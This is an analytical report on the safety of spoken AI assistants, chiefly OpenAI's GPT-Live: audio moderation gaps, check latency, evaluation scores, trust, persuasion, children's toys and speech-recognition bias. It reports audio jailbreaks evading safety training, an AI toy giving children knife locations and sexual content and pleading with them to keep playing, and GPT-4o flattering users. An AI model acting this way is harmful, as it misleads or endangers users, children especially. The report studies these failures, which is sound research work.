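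Interruptions matter more now because a full-duplex model lets users talk while it is speaking. OpenAI's red teaming for GPT-Live included audio disturbances. The company reports that later rounds showed its fixes were robust, but it gives no separate results for noise or interruptions.

Evidence from outside OpenAI is less encouraging. *JALMBench*, which tested 12 audio language models with more than 1,000 hours of recordings, found that safety training in text carries over only partially to audio. The extent depends on the model's architecture, and models that interleave audio with text do better than others. These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because *JALMBench* tests attempts to get around a model's training, whereas OpenAI's comparison reused its standard safety tests. *JALMBench* also found that general-purpose moderation helped audio models only slightly against deliberate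 evasion.

### What the transcript hides

A user who says "I'm fine" cheerfully and one who says it through tears produce the same transcript. So do a friend who jokes "I know where you live" and a stalker who means it. A person listening would usually hear the difference, but a text classifier can only infer it from the surrounding words.

Transcription can also remove evidence of a speaker's age. If a nine-year-old asks the assistant to play her boyfriend in a story, her voice may reveal her age immediately, but the transcript may contain nothing an adult couldn't have said, particularly if the request is short. Typed chats can lack evidence of age too, but in a spoken conversation the provider receives that evidence and discards it before the safety check.

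The transcript also leaves out sounds that aren't speech, such as sobbing or breaking glass. These could change the meaning of a calm request for advice about an angry partner.

The assistant's delivery can also be a problem. A speech-to-speech model can whisper an ordinary sentence suggestively or read a bedtime story in a menacing voice, and the words will pass any text check. OpenAI restricted erotic speech because of the effect of hearing it, but enforced the restriction by looking for requests in the user's words. That method catches a user who asks for an erotic scene but would miss a model that drifts into a seductive tone while discussing the weather.

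Checking only the transcript also causes false alarms. If a thriller is playing on television, the transcription software may add an actor's death threat to the user's message. The software can also invent violent sentences, as Whisper did with the "terror knife", and a classifier given only the transcript can't distinguish them from sentences someone said.

### Classifiers that work on the sound itself

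A classifier can also label audio directly, without a transcript. OpenAI used two such classifiers for GPT-4o. One checked that the model spoke only in its preset voices. The other detected and blocked music, since a transcript of a song contains the lyrics but not the melody.

Both had narrow tasks. An assistant is either using the chosen preset voice or it isn't, and OpenAI could collect clear examples of each. A threatening or sexual tone is much harder to define. People who label training clips will disagree about borderline cases, and norms for loudness and teasing differ between families and countries. A classifier trained on one group's judgments may flag another group's normal speech.

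Guessing age from the voice is also unreliable, as the *VoxSafeBench* results showed. A system that relied on such guesses would treat some adults as children and miss many children. A guess could still be a reason for caution, such as declining romantic role-play, where a mistake would do an adult little harm, but it would be a poor basis for closing an account.

OpenAI says in its launch post that it trained age-appropriate behaviour for teenagers into GPT-Live and lets parents decide whether their teenager can use ChatGPT Voice. These controls depend on the account, so they help less when a child borrows an adult's phone.

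Online games faced the problem of moderating live speech before assistant providers did, because players talk to one another. Roblox, a games platform with many young users, has developed a classifier that labels players' speech directly from the audio. A games platform can't control what players say, so it mostly warns or mutes them after an offence, and a warning that comes a few seconds late can still discourage the next insult. An assistant's provider, however, controls one of the two speakers and can try to stop a harmful sentence before the assistant says it.

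The harms also sound different. Abuse between players often comes with shouting or mockery, so the sound helps identify it. An assistant that gives dangerous medical advice will probably do so in a calm, friendly voice, so only the words reveal the danger. A provider therefore needs a text check even if it has a good audio classifier. The audio classifier is most useful for giving the text check information that the transcript lacks, such as that the speaker is crying.

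### How late does a check act?

At 150 words a minute, each word takes 0.4 seconds, so an assistant would take eight seconds to say this 20-word sentence: "Keep taking the tablets your doctor gave you for the pain, and if they stop working just double the dose."

A check that waits for the end of the sentence can't begin until eight seconds in. If it takes 0.3 seconds to run, it finishes at 8.3 seconds, after the listener has heard everything. A check that runs every half second can detect "double" at 7.5 seconds and stop the speech at 7.8, partway through the word "dose". The more frequent check gains only half a second here because the dangerous words come at the end of the sentence.

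It gains much more when the danger comes early. If the assistant began with "Double the dose", the half-second check could stop it after four or five words, whereas the other check would let all 20 through. In the worst case, the number of words that the listener hears after the harm becomes recognisable is:

extra words = speaking rate × (time between checks + running time)

At 2.5 words a second, with half a second between checks and 0.3 seconds to run each one, the formula gives two words. It assumes that transcription is instant, but transcription takes time, which adds to the total.

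Safety checks that run frequently during speech have to judge incomplete sentences. An assistant might say, "You can take these two medicines together, but only if your doctor has checked your kidneys and lowered the dose." The full sentence is cautious, but after three seconds the assistant has said only "You can take these two medicines together", which could be dangerous advice. If the system cuts the speech off there, it makes a safe answer unsafe because the listener never hears the condition.

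More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. In a ten-minute conversation in which the assistant talks half the time, a system that checks every half second makes 600 checks. One that checks every eight-second sentence makes about 38. If each check has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

checking every half second: 1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45%

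checking every sentence: 1 − 0.999^38 ≈ 4%

Successive checks half a second apart cover nearly the same words, so their errors are not independent and the true figure would be lower than 45 percent. The frequent check still needs a lower error rate per check than the slower one to be equally tolerable, even though it has less context.

The provider could delay the audio by 0.8 seconds, enough to cover the two extra words. But in a full-duplex conversation, that delay would make the assistant's "mhmm" come too late and keep it talking for 0.8 seconds after an interruption, unless the system handled those cases separately.

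Checking the user's request gives the classifier more time in any design. If somebody openly asks for something forbidden, the classifier can finish before the assistant reaches the harmful part of its answer. Whether the classifier can keep up with the assistant's speech matters most when an innocent question gets a harmful answer, or when the meaning of a request becomes clear only after several exchanges.

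### What GPT-Live does when a check finds something

A system that can only block or allow speech will either raise many false alarms or raise many alarms too late. GPT-Live has five responses, including some gentler than blocking, so the system can act on weaker evidence.

When a safety check raises an alarm, the system can steer the model towards a safer reply. This suits uncertain alarms, because if the alarm is false, the user may only get a slightly cautious answer. But steering changes only what the assistant says next. If it has already said "double the dose", it needs to correct itself aloud, because changing the subject would leave the bad advice uncorrected.

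The system can also interrupt the reply. This limits how much harmful speech is spoken, but the medicine example shows that half a sentence can mislead. An interruption therefore works better with the next option, a spoken safety message, which can replace the missing half. A user with the phone in a pocket can hear the message, but so can everyone else in the room, and a message about suicide could reveal something the user has told nobody.

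Support resources are more private and last longer in text than in speech. For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's support for typed chats, including expert-vetted crisis helplines. A user can tap a phone number on a screen, whereas few people in distress would remember one they heard once. But someone talking to an assistant may not be looking at the screen, so displaying a message doesn't ensure that they see it.

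The last option is to end the conversation, which OpenAI reserves for higher-risk cases. Hanging up is clearly right when someone seeks instructions for a biological weapon, and OpenAI has built monitors that may do so. The company can also give repeat abusers worse service or act against their accounts. Hanging up on a suicidal person is much riskier, because it removes the only voice they are talking to. If a teenager shows signs of possible self-harm, OpenAI may also notify a linked parent, which continues the help after the call.

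OpenAI designed these safeguards to match those of its text models, but the system card reports no measurements of them, such as the usual delay between a harmful phrase and their response, the share of harmful replies they stop, or the number of harmless conversations they interrupt. OpenAI published accuracy figures for the classifier that guarded GPT-4o's preset voices, so it could do the same for these checks. An outside researcher could measure at least the delay by recording test conversations.

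### GPT-Live's voice-native evaluations

OpenAI did publish scores for the safety of GPT-Live's answers. It built two voice-native safety evaluations, based on spoken prompts and the ways people use voice.

One starts from recordings of real conversations that people had agreed to share to help improve the models. OpenAI removed personal information and selected difficult cases, in which the models behind Advanced Voice Mode had not yet given ideal answers. The other uses synthetic prompts, which OpenAI generated as text from its safety policies to target rare situations and the boundaries of the rules, then converted to speech.

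The table gives the scores for GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users at launch, and for its predecessor in Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are safer. The card doesn't define the score, but it appears to be the share of acceptable answers.

| Subject | Real prompts: Advanced | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
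| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Responses about illicit behaviour improved greatly on both synthetic prompts and real users' prompts. On the real prompts, unacceptable answers fell from 26% to 3%. Responses about mental health improved greatly on synthetic prompts but not at all on real ones, and GPT-Live-1 still mishandled 16% of the synthetic cases.

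Free users got a smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, which was usually somewhat less safe on real prompts. It scored 0.92 on self-harm and 0.84 on mental health, while the larger model scored 0.96 and 0.90. If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, the smaller model failed twice as often on the self-harm prompts. It still improved on its predecessor, which scored 0.81 and 0.78.

### The decline on emotional reliance

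GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the assistant, rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real ones. OpenAI notes that the fall is not statistically significant.

Chance could explain the fall, though there may still have been a real change. OpenAI doesn't report the number of prompts. If there were 200, the formula would give a margin of 0.07, or 7 points, for these two scores, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of one. The 23-point gain on illicit behaviour would then be far too large for chance to explain.

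OpenAI's explanation suggests that results from the two tests might differ because the synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. The company warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use. Dependence on the assistant seems a likely example, since it can develop over many friendly exchanges, none of which breaks a rule. A moderation classifier that checks one sentence at a time would also miss it.

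When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, it announced that it would monitor emotional reliance over the longer term. This is the right kind of follow-up because testing single answers can't show how months of conversation affect a person.

### Why the gains may be smaller than they look

The way OpenAI chose the prompts favours the new model. If a test consisted only of prompts the old model had failed, the old model would score close to zero, and a new model that was no better overall but failed on different prompts would score much higher. The effect must be milder in OpenAI's tests, since Advanced Voice Mode scored as high as 0.96 on some subjects, but part of each gain may still come from the selection. The fall in the emotional reliance score is harder to dismiss, because the selection should have pushed that score up.

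The GPT-Live card also has no score for needless refusals, which the GPT-4o card reported. A model that refused every request with a hint of illegality would score very well on illicit behaviour but be useless to a novelist or a locksmith. Without a score for needless refusals, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 comes from better judgment and how much from more frequent refusals.

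OpenAI tested GPT-Live together with its backend model, which is how users get it. The scores don't show how safe the voice model is when it answers on its own. ChatGPT Voice can also now use newer backend models than the one tested in July.

### How much of the test was about sound?

For the real prompts, OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, then generated the model's response, then evaluated that response for safety. It is unclear from this description whether the model received the original recording or the transcript.

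If GPT-Live received only the transcript, the test measured how it responds to what people say aloud, which often differs from what they type. It did not measure whether the model detects a sob or a child's voice, or whether background noise makes it less safe. If the model received the recording, the test covered those features of the input. In either case, a grader that evaluates only the words of the answer would miss a seductive or mocking delivery.

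The synthetic prompts reached the model as audio, so that test shows GPT-Live usually applies its rules to spoken requests. But software produced the speech, which may not have the tone of a frightened or drunk person. Neither test, as OpenAI describes it, isolates the effect of the voice. A better test would use two recordings of the same words, one cheerful and one in tears, and check whether the model's answers differ when they should.

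### Why the scores are not rates in normal use

A score of 0.97 does not mean that three in every hundred ordinary conversations go wrong. OpenAI chose hard prompts and did not weight them by how often they occur. The rate at which such failures occur in real use would be:

failures = share of exchanges that are this difficult × share of those that the model mishandles

If one exchange in 10,000 were as difficult as the test prompts, a 3 percent failure rate would mean three failures per million exchanges, and a 26 percent rate would mean 26. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and the true share surely differs between subjects. The model may also fail occasionally on easy prompts, which the tests did not cover.

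Only measurements of live conversations can show how common a problem is among users. For its text model GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguished these online measurements from offline tests, which come closer to a worst case. It published early online results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but the GPT-Live card contains no online results for voice.

Those measurements would also depend partly on transcripts if the monitoring uses them. A classifier that misses a threatening tone during a conversation will miss it again when OpenAI counts threats, so the count would be too low. OpenAI could check the count by having people listen to a random sample of the conversations that users have agreed to share.

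The July scores also describe a model that many paying users no longer use. Plus and Pro subscribers now talk to GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI opened to developers on November 19, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026). The new model recognises speech more accurately and keeps its voice and accent steadier when it switches languages, but these improvements don't establish that its answers are equally safe. The July scores can't replace the separate system card that OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists for GPT-Live-1.1.

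## Does hearing an answer change how far people trust it or grow attached to it?

Automated checks miss some bad answers and catch others too late, so the listener has to notice the mistake. This is harder for a listener than for a reader, who can skim a long answer, go back to a suspicious number and click on a source. A listener hears each sentence once, at the assistant's pace, and usually hears no source. The listener can interrupt to ask where a claim came from, but that takes more effort than glancing at a link.

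OpenAI's ChatGPT shows visual cards during spoken conversations for subjects such as weather, stocks and sports, but these can help only users who are looking at the screen.

### The same words, heard and read

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, tested whether people are more likely to believe the same words when they hear them than when they read them. They ran the experiment twice, with 399 and then 398 people living in Germany. Some participants read short answers laid out like search results, and the others heard an Alexa voice read the same text. Each person judged six answers, on questions such as how many bones the human body has and what to do if you meet a wolf. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf.

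The table gives the average credibility ratings, from 1 to 7.

| Answers | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, first experiment | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| False, first experiment | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Accurate, second experiment | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| False, second experiment | 5.24 | 5.56 |

People believed accurate answers about equally whether they read or heard them. Errors lowered belief in written answers by about 0.6 points, but in spoken answers by only 0.3 or 0.4.

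Psychologists often express such a gap as a share of the normal spread between people:

d = (average when heard − average when read) / standard deviation

Across all the answers, speech had a small effect in both experiments, with d about 0.25. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener would give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if speech made no difference. Readers weren't good at spotting mistakes either, since they rated the false answers above 5 out of 7.

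Gaiser and Utz also varied the source of the answers. In both experiments, listeners rated answers with no source about the same as answers from a reputable source. Readers rated unsourced answers lower in the first experiment but not in the second, so it isn't clear that a missing source matters more to readers than to listeners. Participants knew whether their answers came from a "smart speaker" or a "search engine", so some of the difference between listeners' and readers' ratings may reflect what they thought of those devices.

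Spoken recommendations for beer, brownies and blenders also influenced people more than written ones in research by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, as described by Stanford Graduate School of Business. In *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), Stokes and colleagues found that people trusted spoken information about uncertain data more than text or charts, and sometimes made riskier decisions after hearing it.

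Other findings are mixed, however. Gaiser and Utz cite a WhatsApp experiment that found no significant difference between audio and text messages, and research on online news in which people responded better to text. The effect therefore seems to depend on the material and on what people compare the voice with.

Hearing several answers wouldn't necessarily make listeners more critical. In an experiment reported in *Hear Me Out* (2023), people judged five Google results of different quality. Those who read the results came significantly closer to the true ranking than those who heard them, perhaps because a listener has to remember the first result while judging the fifth.

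Visible sources don't guarantee that anyone checks them, either. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to open them. People might likewise trust a spoken assistant more if it named its sources, without checking them.

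In her doctoral thesis, summarised in IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), Gaiser suggests interactive ways for listeners to verify an answer, but points out that these work only if people use them. An assistant could, without being asked, say when it is unsure and offer to send the source to the user's phone before the user acts on medical or financial advice.

### Can a spoken conversation change somebody's mind?

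Before releasing GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, OpenAI tested whether the model could change people's political opinions. More than 3,800 people took part, all in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race comfortably. Some heard a recorded message in either an AI or a human voice, while others had a conversation with the model or with another person. OpenAI then measured how much their preferences between hypothetical parties had changed.

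The AI recordings shifted opinion 78 percent as much as the human recordings, and the AI conversations 65 percent as much as the human conversations. A week later, almost no effect remained. OpenAI put it at 0.8 percent for AI conversations and −0.72 percent for AI recordings. The debriefing, in which participants heard the opposing arguments, came after this second survey, so it can't explain why the effect faded.

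OpenAI rated the voice model a low risk for persuasion and the text model slightly above the threshold for medium. The tests differed, so these ratings don't show that speech persuades less than text. For text, OpenAI compared the model's articles and chats with articles by professional writers on particular political topics. The voice test measured party preference, which may be harder to change than an opinion on one policy. The results also describe a model that OpenAI has since retired. Human persuaders are a demanding standard, and an AI that is 65 percent as effective could still matter if it talks to far more people.

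Most research on AI persuasion since then has used text. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the largest project, which involved nearly 77,000 participants in Britain and 91,000 conversations.

A trial from October 2026 extends this work to speech. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views instead. In some conversations the researchers told the model to defend one side or the other, and in the rest they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anybody.

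When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points towards that view relative to the control group. When it argued the opposite, they moved 0.38 points the other way. When it had no assigned position, opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The voice was available to both sides, so it can't explain why one persuaded more than the other. But the model addressed the stated reasons of 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it when it defended "not far enough", and only 25 percent when it defended "too far", where it more often hedged or changed the subject. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model argued better for the view its training favoured, but accept that there may be fewer good arguments for the other side.

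The model flattered people or avoided challenging them in at least 87 percent of conversations on each side. People who got this treatment felt that the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. This evidence is limited because there were few conversations without such treatment to compare against. Still, it suggests that users' own reports are a poor measure of whether an assistant influenced them.

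The system was a cascaded pipeline that let people interrupt, rather than a full-duplex model like GPT-Live. The trial had no text group and no follow-up, so it can't show whether speech added anything or whether the new opinions lasted. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) included both speech and text, and both moved opinions more than control conversations did. But only 24 people used speech, and they could read the transcript as they talked.

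### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

Trust in one answer can fade in a week, but people who talk to an assistant every day may come to depend on it. During early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together". The company warned that a humanlike voice could make users more attached to the assistant and reduce their need for human company. This might help lonely people but harm healthy relationships.

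*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that tested this. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to ordinary text chat, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

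Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. Problematic use meant compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

The table compares the three versions. The last two columns show how each voice group differed from the text group after the researchers adjusted for starting scores and daily use. Negative numbers are better.

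| Version | Average daily use | Loneliness, compared with text | Emotional dependence, compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes | −0.03 | −0.11 |

On these figures, voice users did slightly better than text users, but the differences are tiny on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for dependence. They shrank or disappeared among people who talked for longer. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less with other people and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

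Across all the versions, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers assigned the version and the topic but not the number of minutes, so this doesn't show that longer conversations made people lonelier. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes only part of this problem. Someone whose partner left in the second week might both use the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little.

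Adjusting for daily use also makes the comparison between voice and text harder to interpret. People were assigned to voice or text at random, so the voices themselves probably led people to talk for longer. If long use is harmful, comparing people with equal minutes hides the harm a voice does by keeping them talking. It can also mean comparing different kinds of people. Someone who types for ten minutes a day may be unusually keen on chatbots, while someone who talks for that long may just enjoy the voice.

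Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could equally have caused these changes. Most participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so we can learn little from the trial about people who talk to an assistant for hours.

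Text users had more emotional conversations than voice users. They disclosed more about themselves, and 47 percent of the text version's messages were empathetic, compared with 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral one. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may type things they wouldn't say where others could hear.

The engaging voice, however, ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in 14 percent of its messages, compared with 3 percent for text. Fang and colleagues think this may be partly because it interrupted people. GPT-Live waits through pauses, which should make interruptions less common.

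A voice assistant that converses better might also keep people talking longer. OpenAI reports that testers strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode after conversations of five to ten minutes. Neither that preference nor GPT-Live's emotional-reliance scores measure how months of use affect a person.

### Children and talking toys

The trials above tested adults. A four-year-old who can't read or type has little use for a text chatbot but can talk to a voice assistant for an hour. The child can't read a warning or check a source, and may not understand that the friendly voice belongs to a machine. OpenAI lists bedtime stories among the uses of ChatGPT's voice features.

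Toymakers have put the same kind of model into teddy bears and small robots. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of AI toys, some sold for children as young as three. Kumma, a bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy and running on GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sex in detail. The toys deflected many unsuitable questions at first, but their safeguards weakened in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. Some also acted dismayed when the tester wanted to stop playing.

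FoloToy took Kumma off the market for a safety review, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. FoloToy soon put the bear back on sale. In December two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to several toymakers to ask about their safeguards. In January 2026 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots to children. The same month Common Sense Media, which advises parents on technology, recommended against such toys for children aged five and under.

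The tests show that the failures were easy to trigger in a product already on sale. The testers were adults looking for failures, though, so the results don't show how often a child hears something dangerous during ordinary play. Kumma's answers would have been just as unsuitable on a screen, but a three-year-old couldn't have read them. A parent in the next room would also have no reason to look for a transcript of what the toy said.

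The toys' pleas to keep playing are a separate problem from their speech, because a maker could program the same pleas into a toy that displayed text or remove them from one that speaks. Small children are the most likely to take the pleas seriously, and they have the least control over when playtime ends.

### Voice, manner and long use

Besides speaking aloud, a voice assistant differs from a page of text by answering questions directly and conversationally, often over many conversations with the same user. Any of these differences could affect trust or attachment.

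*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) came closest to separating the effect of sound from the effect of conversation. In two experiments, 1,222 people received identical information in one of three forms: an encyclopedia page, a voice assistant's answer, or a chatbot's reply that appeared on the screen as if being typed. Some of the information contained errors or contradicted itself.

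In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate information from faulty information when they heard it than when they read it on the encyclopedia page. In the first experiment, they did better with the typed chat than with the voice, and about as well as with the page. In the second, they did worse with the typed chat than with the page, and no better than with the voice. Brand names such as Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference.

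A conversational format can make errors harder to notice even without speech. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, people rated false health information as more credible in a text conversation with a chatbot than in an article. A discussion forum had a similar effect, so the cause may be the conversational form rather than anything specific to AI.

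Anderl and colleagues also asked people how strongly they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being. The typed chat scored slightly higher than the voice, and both scored well above the encyclopedia. But in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans saw a mock chatbot as more human when it both displayed its text and read it aloud than when it only displayed it. The quality of the voice may matter, and neither experiment used one as natural as GPT-Live's.

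In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, listeners reported as much mental effort as readers but found the information harder to follow. This fits the explanation that people who can't look back have less chance to notice when one sentence contradicts an earlier one. An assistant could reduce this problem by giving shorter answers and repeating important numbers, without sounding any less human.

The four-week trial can't separate the effects of voice and manner as clearly, because the instructions for each voice changed its words as well as its tone. The neutral voice offered less empathy than the engaging one, so its worse results among heavy users may come from what it said. To separate the causes, researchers would need to give people the same replies in speech and in text, in both a warm and a plain style, and randomly assign each person a daily time limit. Two options for each factor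 would make eight groups, and a ninth group without a chatbot would show whether using one left people better or worse off.

What providers should change depends on the cause of the harm. If the cause is flattery or pleading with users to stay, providers should train that behavior out of both text and voice models. If it is long use, reminders and daily limits would help more than a duller voice, particularly since the duller voice in the MIT and OpenAI trial had worse results among the people who used it most.

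## Who gains from speech, and whom do the safeguards shut out?

A daily limit or a duller voice would be a small nuisance to someone who could type instead. For people who can't see a screen, use a keyboard or read easily, speech may be the only convenient way to use an assistant, so the same restriction would affect them more.

### Who depends on spoken assistants?

In "Accessibility Came by Accident" (2018), Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater analysed 346 customer reviews of the Amazon Echo that mentioned a disabled user, and interviewed 16 people with visual impairments who used such devices at home. People with a range of disabilities used the Echo, sometimes for purposes such as speech therapy. Because reviewers had chosen to buy the product, the study shows that some disabled people benefit but not how many.

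Blind people could already use text chatbots through software that reads the screen aloud. A spoken assistant spares them from navigating menus and pages. For someone whose hands are paralysed or shake badly, it replaces typing.

Older people don't always get the benefits they expect. In 2020 Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater reported on seven older adults, none of them a frequent computer user, who had an Echo Dot at home for three weeks. They had expected reminders to be useful but found them too awkward and unreliable to use. They did regularly ask it about health, where a listener who doesn't notice a mistake could come to real harm.

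The best evidence on how speech helps people who read little comes from telephone services simpler than AI assistants. Patel and colleagues (2010) followed 51 small farmers in Gujarat, India, who could phone a service for seven months to record farming questions and hear other people's questions and answers. The question forum was the service's most popular feature. In an earlier trial in rural Gujarat, people completed more tasks by pressing keys than by speaking commands. Hearing information can therefore help people even when software recognises their speech badly.

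OpenAI's figure of 150 million weekly users doesn't separate people who need speech from those who just like it. GPT-Live waits through pauses, which should help people who stammer or speak slowly, since a silence-based turn detector would often cut them off. But OpenAI has not published a test with such speakers.

### Whom does speech exclude?

An assistant that only speaks is useless to someone who can't hear it. Deaf people can type to ChatGPT instead, so they lose little from a separate voice mode as long as the text version can do the same things. They lose more when a business replaces its web form or text chat with a voice agent. Some will then need captions or a relay service, in which an operator speaks what the deaf person types.

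Some people can hear the assistant but can't make it understand them. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers and found that they made more errors with Black American speakers than with white ones. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), the gap remained when the speakers used identical phrases, so the team traced it to how the software processed sound rather than to word choice.

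In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer speech recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. All nine had their highest word error rate for Black speakers. The table compares two of them with the 2020 averages.

| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
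| Five commercial systems, 2020 | 35% | 19% | 16 | 1.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

The 2020 recordings differ in kind from the others, so the table doesn't measure progress. It does show that one number can't describe fairness, because a Black user would get fewer errors from Qwen3-ASR than from Whisper even though the ratio between the two groups' error rates is much larger for Qwen3-ASR. That ratio matters more when a provider uses transcripts to police its users, because one group would then face more mistaken accusations than the other.

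Ginjala and colleagues also found that Indian and African accents were the hardest for every recogniser. Qwen3-ASR had the smallest relative gap between accents, with error rates from 4.4 percent for the easiest to 8.0 percent for the hardest. Moderate background noise raised its error rate for Indian accents from 7.8 to 11.3 percent, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly.

Whisper large-v3 got 19.0 percent of words wrong for Indian accents, a higher error rate than two smaller versions of Whisper. Half of these errors were words it had added, nearly ten for every hundred spoken, compared with about one for an American accent. It turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", a fluent sentence that a reviewer would have no reason to doubt. If a provider ran its moderation classifier on such transcripts, Indian users would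 face a greater risk of being held responsible for words they never said.

Speech recognisers also tend to do worse with children and older adults than with people in between, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025). *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that gaps can widen for the worst-served groups even while the overall error rate falls.

The size of any particular gap is less certain. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers measure these gaps inconsistently and can reach wrong conclusions if they ignore other differences between speakers. The paper demonstrates the problem on Fair-Speech, the dataset Ginjala and colleagues used to compare ethnic groups.

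These are tests of recognisers, and a speech-to-speech model may understand people better or worse. In 2024 OpenAI gave GPT-4o four tests of knowledge and common sense, spoken in the same 27 English voices it used to check the model's safety. The model did marginally, but not significantly, worse with these voices than with OpenAI's own preset voices. The test speech was again synthetic, and the company described the speakers by country and gender, not by disability.

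### How well do recognisers understand impaired speech?

Illness or injury can weaken a person's control of the muscles used in speech, a condition called dysarthria. *Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* (2023) tested Apple's speech recogniser on short Italian phrases. The recogniser got 53.4 percent of words wrong for people with dysarthria and 8.7 percent for a comparison group.

Developers had few recordings of impaired speech to learn from. The Speech Accessibility Project collects them from volunteers with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a past stroke. The University of Illinois leads the project, and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft participate. By May 2026 researchers were working with recordings from 959 speakers, the largest collection of its kind, according to *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric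 Speech Recognition* (2026).

The project has run two public competitions. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, report that the first competition's winning system had a word error rate of 8.11 percent, compared with 17.82 percent for an unmodified version of Whisper. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the speech.

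*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes one company's entry in the second competition, which reached 11.69 percent against an official baseline of 21.53 percent. Only 13 of the 193 test speakers had Parkinson's disease, and many more had conditions that make speech harder for software to recognise, so the higher figures don't mean that recognisers got worse.

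Nguyen and colleagues reported results by condition for 41 people whose speech was not in the training data. The table shows the share of characters, not words, that the recogniser got wrong.

| Condition | Speakers | Before training on impaired speech | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| ALS | 10 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.4% | 8.5% |
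| Stroke | 4 | 20.6% | 8.6% |

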